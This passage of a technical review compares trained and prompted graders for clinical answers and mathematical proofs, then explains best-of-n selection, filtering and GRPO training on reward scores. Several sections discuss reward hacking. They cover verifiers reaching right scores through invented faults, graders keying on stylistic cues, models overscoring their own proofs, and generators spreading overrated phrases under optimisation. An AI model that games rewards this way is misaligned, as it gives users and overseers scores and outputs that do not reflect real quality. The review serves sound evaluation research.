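The estimates use the clinicians' average scores on all 521 pairs, so they cover slightly different pairs from ClinRM's figures, but the results are still close enough to undermine the test. The 95% confidence interval for ClinRM's agreement on clinical accuracy (65.5% to 78.2%) includes the rule's 69%. ClinRM may have scored the content well, or it may have rewarded the style that its own scores had encouraged. Testing it on pairs of responses from the same version of the generator would distinguish these explanations.

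It would also be worth comparing ClinRM with a program that only checks each response's chosen letter against the answer key. ClinRM and the clinicians both saw the reference answer, and the clinicians' accuracy scores rose by 2.18 points on average where training had corrected a wrong final choice and fell by 1.88 where it had made a right one wrong. The original model chose the correct option for 28% of the full set of test questions and the trained version for 32%, with almost no correlation between their results. Exactly one response should therefore be correct in about 42% of the 521 pairs, or about 220. The program could choose between the responses in all of these pairs, but the paper doesn't report how often clinicians would have agreed with it.

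There is therefore better evidence that ClinRM can judge presentation than that it can judge psychiatric content. The evidence on psychiatric content also covers only multiple-choice questions with a known answer, unlike the cases psychiatrists see in practice.

### ProMedical-RM against general models

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a trained medical reward model with strong prompted judges. The training set has about 52,000 medical questions from nine public collections, with responses by three language models. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a rubric for each question. Physicians corrected batches of 500 rubrics, and the corrected ones became examples for the next batch, until 96.4% passed review. GPT-4.1 then decided which criteria each response met, and its labels matched experts' labels 93.2% of the time.

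The reward model takes a question, a response and one criterion. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses that differ on that criterion. One pair can differ on many criteria and so supply many training examples, and the model learns why one response is better as well as which one is better. Like other rubric-based graders, it needs a new rubric for every new question.

The criteria fall into three groups: proficiency (mainly accuracy and completeness), excellence (extra qualities such as empathy) and safety. The system chooses between two responses by first comparing how many safety violations each contains. It compares proficiency only if these counts are equal, and excellence only if proficiency is equal too. Under this rule, a response that recommends a dangerous transfusion threshold loses to a vaguer one without the error, even if it scores higher on proficiency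 and excellence.

For the test, licensed physicians checked responses to 795 new questions, criterion by criterion. Their weighted kappa was 0.88, far above the 0.36 implied by HealthBench's figures. Specific criteria probably increased agreement, but the physicians also reviewed a prepared rubric and proposed revisions, which tends to produce more agreement than judging from scratch. The test questions, rubrics and responses came from the same pipeline as the training material, so the test covers new questions but not new generators or a new style of rubric.

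The table shows how often each model agreed with the physicians about which response was better.

| Model | Proficiency (3,625 pairs) | Excellence (1,650 pairs) | Safety (230 pairs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical-RM, trained from Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 92.1% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 89.1% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
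| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.7% | 52.2% | 65.6% | 64.3% |

Training raised ProMedical-RM, a small model, from about chance accuracy on proficiency to nearly the level of the three large prompted models, which all still scored higher. Its ten-point overall advantage over GPT-5 comes from safety, where it was right on 201 of 230 pairs and GPT-5 on 178. A difference of 23 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is a small base for a general claim about medical safety.

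The overall scores are also hard to explain. Every model's overall score is within about four points of its safety score, including that of untrained Qwen3-8B, which was at chance on proficiency. Yet proficiency should usually decide the result, because at most 230 of the 795 questions can have responses that differ on a safety criterion. Frequent false alarms about safety could be lowering the overall scores. Geng and colleagues say only that safety performance limits the overall score, which the published rule does not strictly imply.

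The separate results are therefore more informative. They support using ProMedical-RM to find violations of this project's safety criteria in responses by familiar generators. It caught 86.8% of the violations, and 91.5% of its flags were correct. For GPT-5, the figures were 73.9% and 79.2%.

A second version of the reward model, built from Llama 3 8B, scored 85.4% overall, so the result doesn't depend on one starting model. Medical training alone was not enough to match this score, as Meditron-70B, a much larger model trained on medical text, scored 53.4% as a prompted judge.

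### Physicians' rubrics with a prompted grader

Experts can also set the standard for judging answers without anyone training a reward model on it. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,034 medical questions people had asked public chatbots, each with two answers and the preference of an ordinary user or annotator. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, so any two agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians' choices matched the original preferences only 60% to 64% of the time, so a reward model trained on lay preferences would have learned a noticeably different standard.

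GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question, one physician suggested changes and another audited the result. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed after one round. The project took 111 physicians 632 hours, an average of 5.4 minutes per question. If that covers the three preference judgements, the review and the audit, each took about 65 seconds on average. Physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study took about four minutes to grade a single answer, so some of these checks must have been quick.

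Lyu and colleagues used the rubrics to train a small generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and prompted Qwen3-32B to check which criteria the generator's answers met. Comparing different rubrics for the same questions indirectly measures what the physicians added.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
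| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Generated from 119 general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |

Most of the improvement on HealthBench Hard came with the machine-drafted rubrics. The physicians' revisions added four points on the full HealthBench but lowered the safety score by almost as much. The last row uses principles that the researchers and physicians drew from the revised rubrics, such as giving ordered next steps when an emergency can't be ruled out. Those principles worked about as well as individual revision, and researchers can use them to generate rubrics for new questions without involving another physician. All these scores measure the trained generator, so they are weak evidence of how accurately Qwen3-32B graded.

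The direct check on the grader, Qwen3-32B, compared its verdicts with GPT-4.1's. The two models agreed on 87.6% of 11,446 judgements from 1,000 HealthBench questions. A version of Qwen3 seven times as large agreed with GPT-4.1 87.9% of the time, and the 4-billion-parameter version 76.4%. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians only moderately, so a grader could match it by making the same mistakes. The comparison justifies using the cheaper model in place of GPT-4.1, but it doesn't show that either would agree with a physician about a new clinical answer.

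### When training on grades beats prompting

Geng and colleagues' results suggest that training helps most where experts apply a standard that a general model would not predict. What counts as a safety violation depends partly on convention, such as how explicitly an answer must warn of a risk. Accuracy and completeness depend more on medical knowledge, which large models already have. Yan and colleagues' experiments on short answers showed a similar pattern. Training greatly improved small graders but gave no advantage over the best large prompted judge on the hardest answers.

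Better instructions might achieve part of the same gain. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's most common labelling mistakes concerned how strictly to assess information about medical risks (23% of all errors) and whether an opening sentence answered the question (19%). Inconsistent treatment of disclaimers accounted for another 10%. An instruction could settle some of these points, so a fair comparison would give the prompted judge the physicians' corrections, as written rules or as examples of graded answers. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and a newer general model might do better on the same test.

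ClinRM's developers included a prompted judge in their validation, but it was Qwen3-8B, the model from which they built ClinRM. This comparison can measure what training added to a small model, but not whether a clinic should use ClinRM or a much stronger general model, such as GPT-5, which generated ClinRM's training examples.

Neither Mysior and colleagues nor *MedGUIDE* reports how a prompted judge would have done on the clinical labels. The dental comparison would take little work, since a general model could grade the same 420 answers using the dentists' written guide. The general model might well do better than the classifier, which was trained on only 24 questions, because general models are trained on a great deal of text about dentistry. A comparison for *MedGUIDE* would first need new ratings, preferably by oncologists, for a sample of the 15,500 questions that only the reward model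 has rated on clinical criteria.

The number of distinct questions probably matters a lot, although these systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show it. The best evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who trained generators on between 1,000 and 20,000 questions and kept the amount of computing the same by repeating the smaller sets more often. Performance on HealthBench Hard rose with each increase, and most of the gain came by 5,000 questions. A reward model may benefit in the same way, because it also has to apply a standard to unfamiliar questions, but the experiment didn't test one.

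Training a grader can have benefits besides accuracy. A hospital can run a model with 8 billion parameters on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send patients' questions elsewhere. The model's behaviour also stays the same until someone retrains it, whereas a company can change a commercial model without notice, as Mysior and colleagues point out. A hospital might therefore reasonably accept a trained grader that is slightly less accurate than the best prompted one.

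Either choice requires a set of expert-graded answers to new questions, so it makes sense to collect that set first and try a strong prompted judge on it. If the judge makes systematic mistakes that instructions don't correct, grading enough material to train a reward model is easier to justify.

The table compares the systems by what their developers tested. The results use different measures, so they don't form a ranking.

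| System | Source of the labels | Distinct questions | What was new in the test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding study (Giuffrè and colleagues) | Four medical experts | 13 | Generators | Agreement with experts | 87.9% and 81.2% |
| Dental classifier (Mysior and colleagues) | Two dentists | 24 for training, 6 for testing | Questions | Accuracy | 64% |
| The same classifier | Two dentists | 30, of which 24 were in training | Generators | Kappa with each dentist | 0.32 to 0.56 |
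| *MedGUIDE* | One medical student and five people from other programmes | 500 rated | Questions, probably from the same decision trees | Mean squared error (validation) | 0.28 |
| ClinRM | GPT-5, using psychiatrists' rubric | Training questions from 4,474 articles; 521 for testing | Questions and generators | Agreement with three clinicians, ties excluded | 71.7% on clinical accuracy |
| ProMedical-RM (Geng and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, using rubrics that physicians helped refine | About 52,000 for training, 795 for testing | Questions | Agreement with physicians on the better response | 86.6% (GPT-5: 76.4%) |
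| Prompted Qwen3-32B (Lyu and colleagues) | None; it applies written rubrics | 1,000 for testing | Not applicable | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | 87.6% |

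## Graders trained on marked exams and mathematical proofs

School exams and mathematics competitions supply more expert-marked answers than medicine does, so they allow tests of transfer that few clinical projects can run.

### Student answers

*S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines 14 collections of marked student work. Six contain essays, and eight contain shorter answers in subjects such as chemistry, electronics and computer science. The project's website withholds the marks for the test answers. Researchers can train a grader on the other answers and submit its predictions for the test answers to be scored.

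Their own experiments used prompted judges rather than trained graders. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout marked the answers under six sets of instructions, which combined general marking principles, five marked examples from the same collection, and guidance on working out what the student had understood. Agreement with the human marks was modest. On collections with numerical marks, each model's quadratic weighted kappa averaged about 0.43 for essays and between 0.34 and 0.43 for shorter answers. (This version of Cohen's kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.)

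Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested transfer by replacing the five examples with ones from a different collection. The table shows the percentage change in kappa.

| Examples from | Answers marked | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Other essays | −5.3% | +9.4% | −96.2% |
| Short answers | Other short answers | −13.4% | −9.0% | −17.0% |
| Short answers | Essays | −2.8% | +12.5% | −95.5% |
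| Essays | Short answers | −13.2% | −75.5% | −47.2% |

Borrowed examples lowered every model's agreement on short answers. On essays, the effect ranged from a modest gain to a near-total loss of agreement. Each figure comes from a single draw of five examples. The appendix also lists Llama's falls of 95.5% and 47.2% under different pairs of collections than the main table does.

The essay results are also hard to interpret, because the essays being marked always came from ASAP-AES, a collection of eight essay tasks with scales ranging from 0–3 to 0–60. The paper reports one kappa for the whole collection, which may pool the tasks. Suppose half the essays in a collection have an average mark of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the other half have an average of 36 with a standard deviation of 6. A rule that gives every essay the average mark for its task doesn't distinguish good essays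 from bad ones, yet its pooled kappa is 0.97. Knowing the scales may therefore account for much of the best result on ASAP-AES, 0.96. Llama's result may have collapsed only because it copied the scale of the borrowed examples.

For trained graders, the best evidence on new questions is still SemEval-2013 Task 7 and the German collection of Sun and colleagues, where scores usually fell on questions absent from training. The S-GRADES test set for SciEntsBank has 5,835 answers, exactly as many as SemEval's separate tests for new answers, new questions and new domains combined. A grader submitted to the S-GRADES website would get one score for this mixture, 78% of which comes from new domains, so the score would not show whether the grader did worse on new questions.

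### DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier

A grader has to check the steps of a mathematical proof as well as its last line, because a flawed argument can end in a true statement. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes proofs and a verifier that the company DeepSeek trained to grade them.

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from contest pages on the website Art of Problem Solving and had a language model attempt proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or gap. The paper doesn't report how many proofs the experts scored.

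The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and then gives a score. Reinforcement learning rewards it by

*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore earns half the reward.

As with other generative graders whose training checks only the verdict, the reward does not depend on whether the verifier's reasons are good. If a proof fails because its fifth step divides by a quantity that could be zero, a verifier that gives it 0 for a supposed error in the valid second step still receives the full reward. With only three possible scores, random guessing matches the expert a third of the time. Invented faults are also useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

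Shao and colleagues added a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier. Experts scored the verifier's written assessments according to whether the faults existed and justified the score. The researchers trained the meta-verifier on these expert scores and used its output as an extra factor in the verifier's reward:

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

The term *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Under this formula, a matching score receives no reward if it is based entirely on invented faults.

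On proofs held back for validation, the average quality of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Agreement with the experts' scores therefore revealed neither the problem nor the improvement. The 0.96 may be slightly too high, because the meta-verifier that measured the quality had also supplied the reward.

In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. The verifier assessed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every assessment that reported a fault. Repetition helps catch faults that the verifier sometimes detects, but not faults that it can't detect at all. If it detects a fault in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that 64 attempts all miss it is 0.95<sup>64</sup>, or about 4%.

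Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels aligned well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure and don't report how often the verifier agreed with experts on unseen proofs. Their evidence is indirect. Experts confirmed that the complete system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks.

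### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) directly measured agreement with human graders. Thirteen judges graded 5,062 proofs written by six language models for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They marked 43% of the proofs correct.

About 10% of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. This implies that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs. At the corpus's base rate, this agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80, compared with 0.36 for HealthBench's physicians. Most disagreements came from a judge overlooking an error rather than from unclear instructions.

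Dekoninck and colleagues used some of these grades to train OPC-R1-8B, a generative grader with eight billion parameters. They split the proofs by problem, so the 292 test proofs were for new problems, but they did not hold out any generators. The table shows how often each grader matched the human grade.

| Grader | One assessment | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 89.3% | 90.8% |
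| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B, trained on the corpus | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| The same model before training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Training brought a small model, OPC-R1-8B, close to much larger prompted ones. The margin of error on 292 proofs is at least four points, which is too wide to tell whether OPC-R1-8B or Gemini grades better. GPT-5 matched the human grades about as often as a second judge would.

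Because the generators were familiar, some of this accuracy could come from shortcuts. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a simple classifier on the output of a small embedding model, much as Mysior and colleagues did for dental advice. The classifier can't follow an argument step by step, but it judged 75.3% of the test proofs correctly, more than OPC-R1-8B did before its training.

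Mahdavi and colleagues identified two cues. The word "triangle" predicts an incorrect proof, because language models usually get geometry proofs wrong. Three hyphens between sections predict a correct one, because OpenAI's reasoning models use them and wrote more correct proofs than the other models. A rule using only these cues scored 65.1%. Rejecting every proof would score 64%, about one point less, because Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36% of the test proofs are correct. (Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53.2%, so the two papers may have counted differently.) The classifier's 75% is stronger evidence that the collection contains usable shortcuts.

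### ProofBench's marking schemes

A grade of "incorrect" doesn't distinguish a nearly complete proof from a blank page. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that five experts marked from 0 to 7. The proofs came from three language models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which each attempted the same 145 problems.

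Gemini wrote a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes sound. The scheme for one problem about polynomials gives 1 point for reducing it to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of *x*, and 2 for deducing that a third has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero. The last 2 points are for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. Experts could also credit valid proofs that used a different method. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

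Ma and colleagues tested models prompted to act as graders, but did not train any. The best single model was o3, and its accuracy depended heavily on what other information it was given.

| Material given to o3 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Marking scheme and reference solution | 0.96 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 |
| Neither | 1.68 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Giving it both and taking the median of five assessments reduced the average error to 0.93 points. Errors increased when the researchers replaced the experts' marking scheme with a newly generated one, so part of the accuracy came from using the same scheme as the experts.

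The 0.93 is somewhat optimistic, because Ma and colleagues chose the grader's model, prompt and materials using the same proofs they measured it on. They then had the grader pick the best of 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems, using 464 other proofs in total. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the experts' choices and 2.48 for those of a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect.

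Grading errors also depended on which model wrote the proof. The graders built on o3, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were each least accurate on proofs by their own model. On average, Gemini overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.99, while o3 underscored its own by 0.37. Using a model to grade its own proofs is therefore risky, even with a detailed marking scheme.

The same approach can cover many more problems without training a grader. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write marking schemes for about 5,000 problems and prompted a model with 20 billion parameters to apply them.

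### ProofVerifier's audited labels

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced most human grades with language models' verdicts. Three models gave each machine-written proof a total of five verdicts, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five agreed. They then divided the proofs into batches that shared a source of problems, a way of producing proofs and a generator. Human graders checked a sample of each batch, and the researchers discarded the whole batch if too many labels were wrong. They kept 18 of the 30 batches checked, in which the human graders agreed with the models 94.3% of the time on average.

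The final training set had 20,904 examples, including official solutions and deliberately empty answers. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for grading everything by hand. But requiring all three models to agree tends to remove proofs with subtle errors, because the models disagree about them, and a proof stays in as "correct" if all three miss its error.

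The test set contained 238 proofs of 51 withheld problems, including proofs on which the models had disagreed. Two people graded each proof. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model on this set and on the Open Proof Corpus.

| Training | Open Proof Corpus | Yang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| About 3,000 human-graded proofs (OPC-R1-8B) | 82.0% | 64.6% |
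| 20,904 mostly model-labelled proofs (ProofVerifier-8B) | 75.7% | 76.8% |

Each trained grader did best on material like its own training data. On Yang and colleagues' test, OPC-R1-8B was seven points worse than the untrained model, even though experts had labelled its training data. The comparison favours ProofVerifier, whose training and test proofs came from the same process. Dekoninck and colleagues found that OPC-R1-8B's improvement was smaller on proofs from outside the corpus but did not disappear.

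A larger, 32-billion-parameter ProofVerifier reached 82.4% on the new test, about eight points above GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that had supplied its labels. It could outperform them because a unanimous verdict from the labelling models is more reliable than the verdict of any one model.

The smaller version still missed many errors after training. Its published results on different types of error imply that training raised the share of incorrect proofs it rejected from about 44% to about 57%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted barely changed, from about 91% to about 90%.

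Changes of style were a greater problem. ProofVerifier-8B scored about 68% on versions of the test proofs in the style of textbooks and research articles, and 58.2% on versions in the style of a mathematics forum. The untrained model also did worse on these versions, but ProofVerifier's lead over it shrank from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.3.

Training on varied data seems to make the grader more accurate. Yang and colleagues retrained it on less varied data, keeping between a third and just under half of the examples each time. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points with fewer ways of producing proofs, 3.9 with fewer sources of problems and 2.7 with fewer generators. The test set had only 238 proofs, so the order of the smaller effects is uncertain.

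### LeanPRM's formally checked labels

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader on proof steps labelled using Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Claude models wrote each step twice, once in ordinary mathematical prose and once in Lean's language. They got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in. Steps before the first one that failed Lean's check counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human grading. The grader takes only the prose as input.

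The labels are more reliable for correct proofs than for incorrect ones, because a Lean step can fail even when the mathematics is sound. In a blind audit of 99 proofs, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of the 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed proofs whose first failure seemed to concern only the formal language. But in each of the two largest groups that remained, the auditor had judged 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps to be sound. The auditor may also be wrong, but many of the "incorrect" labels are doubtful.

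Step labels help prevent a grader from reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons, because 70% of the reward depends on labelling the steps correctly. If the first error in a six-step proof is in step 5, a grader that rejects every step from step 2 onwards earns 0.475 instead of 1, even though its verdict on the proof is right.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared this training with training on PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to short-answer mathematics problems. Both graders started from the same four-billion-parameter model and had the same number of training steps. The table's measures differ by row, and its last column gives the range for four prompted commercial models.

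| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |

The grader trained on human labels scored higher than the Lean-trained grader only on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble PRM800K. The Lean-trained grader had its largest lead on LeanPRM-Bench, which came from the same process as its training data, but it also scored higher on three outside tests. This doesn't prove that Lean's labels are better than human ones, because the two training sets contain different kinds of solution. Researchers would have to label the same proofs in both ways to isolate the effect of the labels.

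Training another copy of the model to solve mathematics problems raised its success rate from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not improve its grading. Its score on LeanPRM-Bench stayed at 48.3, and it got slightly worse on the other four tests.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Experts can grade easy problems faster and more reliably than hard ones, so a grader that learned from easy problems and could grade hard ones would save a lot of effort. In the original 2024 experiments, researchers trained reward models on the easier levels of MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and used them to help choose solutions at the harder levels, which improved the choices. But the easy and hard problems came from the same collection and had short final answers, so the format stayed the same.

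The PRM800K-trained grader did worse on a newer test, IMO-GradingBench, which contains human-graded proofs of olympiad problems far harder than most of those in PRM800K. Its balanced accuracy was 57.0%, only three points above the untrained model's. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct. When it chose among 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 35.9% for the Lean-trained grader.

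Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the Open Proof Corpus and tested it on 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions. The competition problems were harder than those in the corpus, and a smaller share of the proofs were correct. They used two prompts, one from the corpus and a stricter one. Precision and recall here are for the verdict "correct".

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
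|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, corpus prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 37.2% |
| Trained, corpus prompt | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8% |
| Untrained, stricter prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 69.3% |
| Trained, stricter prompt | 49.7% | 95.8% | 65.4% |

Training greatly improved the grader when it used the corpus prompt, but the untrained model did just as well with stricter instructions. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the grader on solutions to hard problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions to each problem were right and half were wrong. With the corpus prompt, training raised precision on these from 60.4% to 62.6%, within the variation between runs, and cut recall from 67.4% to 17.2%. They suspect that the grader had learned to spot the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, rather than to check the mathematics.

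Correct proofs are also rarer on harder problems, so a larger share of the proofs a grader accepts is wrong even if its accuracy is unchanged. For example, GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs of two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, though all 48 were seriously flawed. Taking a majority vote over five assessments did not help, and neither did giving it a correct solution.

Some graders can assess hard proofs fairly accurately. On IMO-GradingBench, the four commercial models in the LeanPRM comparison, all newer than GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy between 80.7% and 85.4%. Starting from a stronger model may help more than adding easy training problems, although no experiment covered here compares the two directly.

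### How clinical answers differ from proofs

Unlike a correct proof, a correct clinical answer can become wrong when a new trial changes the guideline. Two current guidelines can also disagree, as they do on the transfusion threshold. Clinical grades therefore need a date and a named standard, and someone has to revise them when the standard changes.

How complete an answer must be is partly a matter of convention in both mathematics and medicine. Dekoninck and colleagues had to tell their judges which omissions a correct proof could contain. LeanPRM's labels count as errors some missing justifications that ProcessBench allows. Graders of medical answers face a similar problem when they decide whether "7 g/dL" is adequate without the exception for heart disease. A reward model trained under one convention will appear to make mistakes when tested under another.

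A skilled reader can check most of a competition proof from the text alone. On the Open Proof Corpus, supplying the official solution changed GPT-5's accuracy by only 0.3 points and OPC-R1-8B's by 0.7. Reasoning alone can't show whether a recommendation such as "transfuse below 7 g/dL" is right, because the evidence is in a clinical trial. A clinical grader must already know that evidence or receive it with the question, so reference answers and guideline passages probably matter more in medicine than in mathematics.

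Clinical answers share the features that caused trouble with proofs. One wrong number can spoil an otherwise good answer, generators have recognisable styles, and some topics produce more errors than others. The transfer failures could therefore recur in medicine. The successes are less likely to carry over, because they relied on judges who mostly agreed and on arguments that readers could check without outside evidence.

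Software can still check parts of a clinical answer, such as a dose calculation, a risk score or a unit conversion. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest extending their method to other fields where an exact checker can verify part of the work. The faulty labels in MedCalc-Bench show that such a checker also needs auditing. It would also accept an answer that gets the arithmetic right but fails to tell a patient with a serious bleed to go to hospital.

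## Using the scores to choose or train answers

A held-out test measures a reward model on answers chosen without regard to their scores. In use, a system keeps the highest-scoring answers, which include those the reward model overrates. Suppose 1% of a generator's answers are wrong but contain a feature, such as a confident opening phrase, that earns them a higher score than any other answer. On a random test set, these answers lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a system that draws *n* independent answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick such an answer with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 5% for five candidates and 63% for a hundred.

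### Choosing one of several answers

Rejection sampling has three steps:

1. The generator writes *n* answers to the same question, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The system keeps the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random, and discards the rest.

Suppose there are five candidates, each with an independent 0.6 probability of being correct. The result depends on what the scorer can distinguish.

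| Scorer | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 60% |
| Separates easy questions from hard ones, but scores all answers to a question equally | 60% |
| Accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones | 87% |
| Perfect | 99% |

The perfect scorer fails only when all five candidates are wrong, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4<sup>5</sup>). The scorer in the third row only accepts or rejects each answer, so the system picks at random among the accepted answers, of which 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, are correct. Drawing more candidates would not help, because the expected share of accepted answers that are wrong would stay the same. The scorer in the second row could have an excellent pooled AUROC, which is why the within-question figure matters here.

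In practice, candidate answers to the same question are rarely independent. If a generator always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, even a perfect scorer can't raise accuracy above 60%. Something like this probably happened in the bleeding study, where choosing the best of five answers added only about one point at low temperatures. A higher temperature makes answers more varied but less accurate, so developers should choose the temperature and *n* together, using validation questions.

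### Withholding doubtful answers

A filter withholds every answer that scores below a threshold. The scorer in the third row has the same error rates as the reward model in the earlier balanced-accuracy example, which let through only 20 of the 100 wrong answers in a set of 1,000. If each of the 1,000 answers was to a different question, the filter leaves 170 questions unanswered, including 90 that the generator had answered correctly.

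Someone has to deal with the questions the filter leaves unanswered. Let *W* be how bad it is to show a wrong answer and *A* how bad it is to have a doctor answer instead. The filter prevents 80 wrong answers and creates 170 abstentions, so it is worthwhile if 80*W* is more than 170*A*, which means a wrong answer must be more than about 2.1 times as bad as an abstention. Getting no answer can be dangerous for a patient with a serious bleed, so the filter needs a safe replacement message, such as advice to call an ambulance. Operators should also count abstentions by topic, because a modest overall rate can hide a topic on which users get almost no answers.

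Combining selection with filtering requires a new threshold. A single incorrect answer passes this filter 20% of the time, but if all five candidates are wrong and pass independently, at least one passes 67% of the time. Developers should therefore set the threshold using answers that have already been selected.

### Training a generator on the score

In reinforcement learning, the score changes the generator itself. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator writes several answers to a question and the reward model scores them. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage:

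*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The program adjusts the generator to make answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely. If every answer to a question gets the same score, the generator learns nothing from that question.

Unlike rejection sampling, which can only pick from what the generator already writes, training changes what it writes. If the reward model overrates a phrase that starts out in 1% of answers, the phrase can become more common with every training step until nearly all answers contain it.

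Over-optimisation can happen with either method. For selection methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it by a threshold, such as a number of candidates, beyond which true quality starts to fall.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy's scores to select answers or to train the model that wrote them, and checked the results with the gold model.

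They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the final distribution of answers differs from the original generator's. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.8 for five candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

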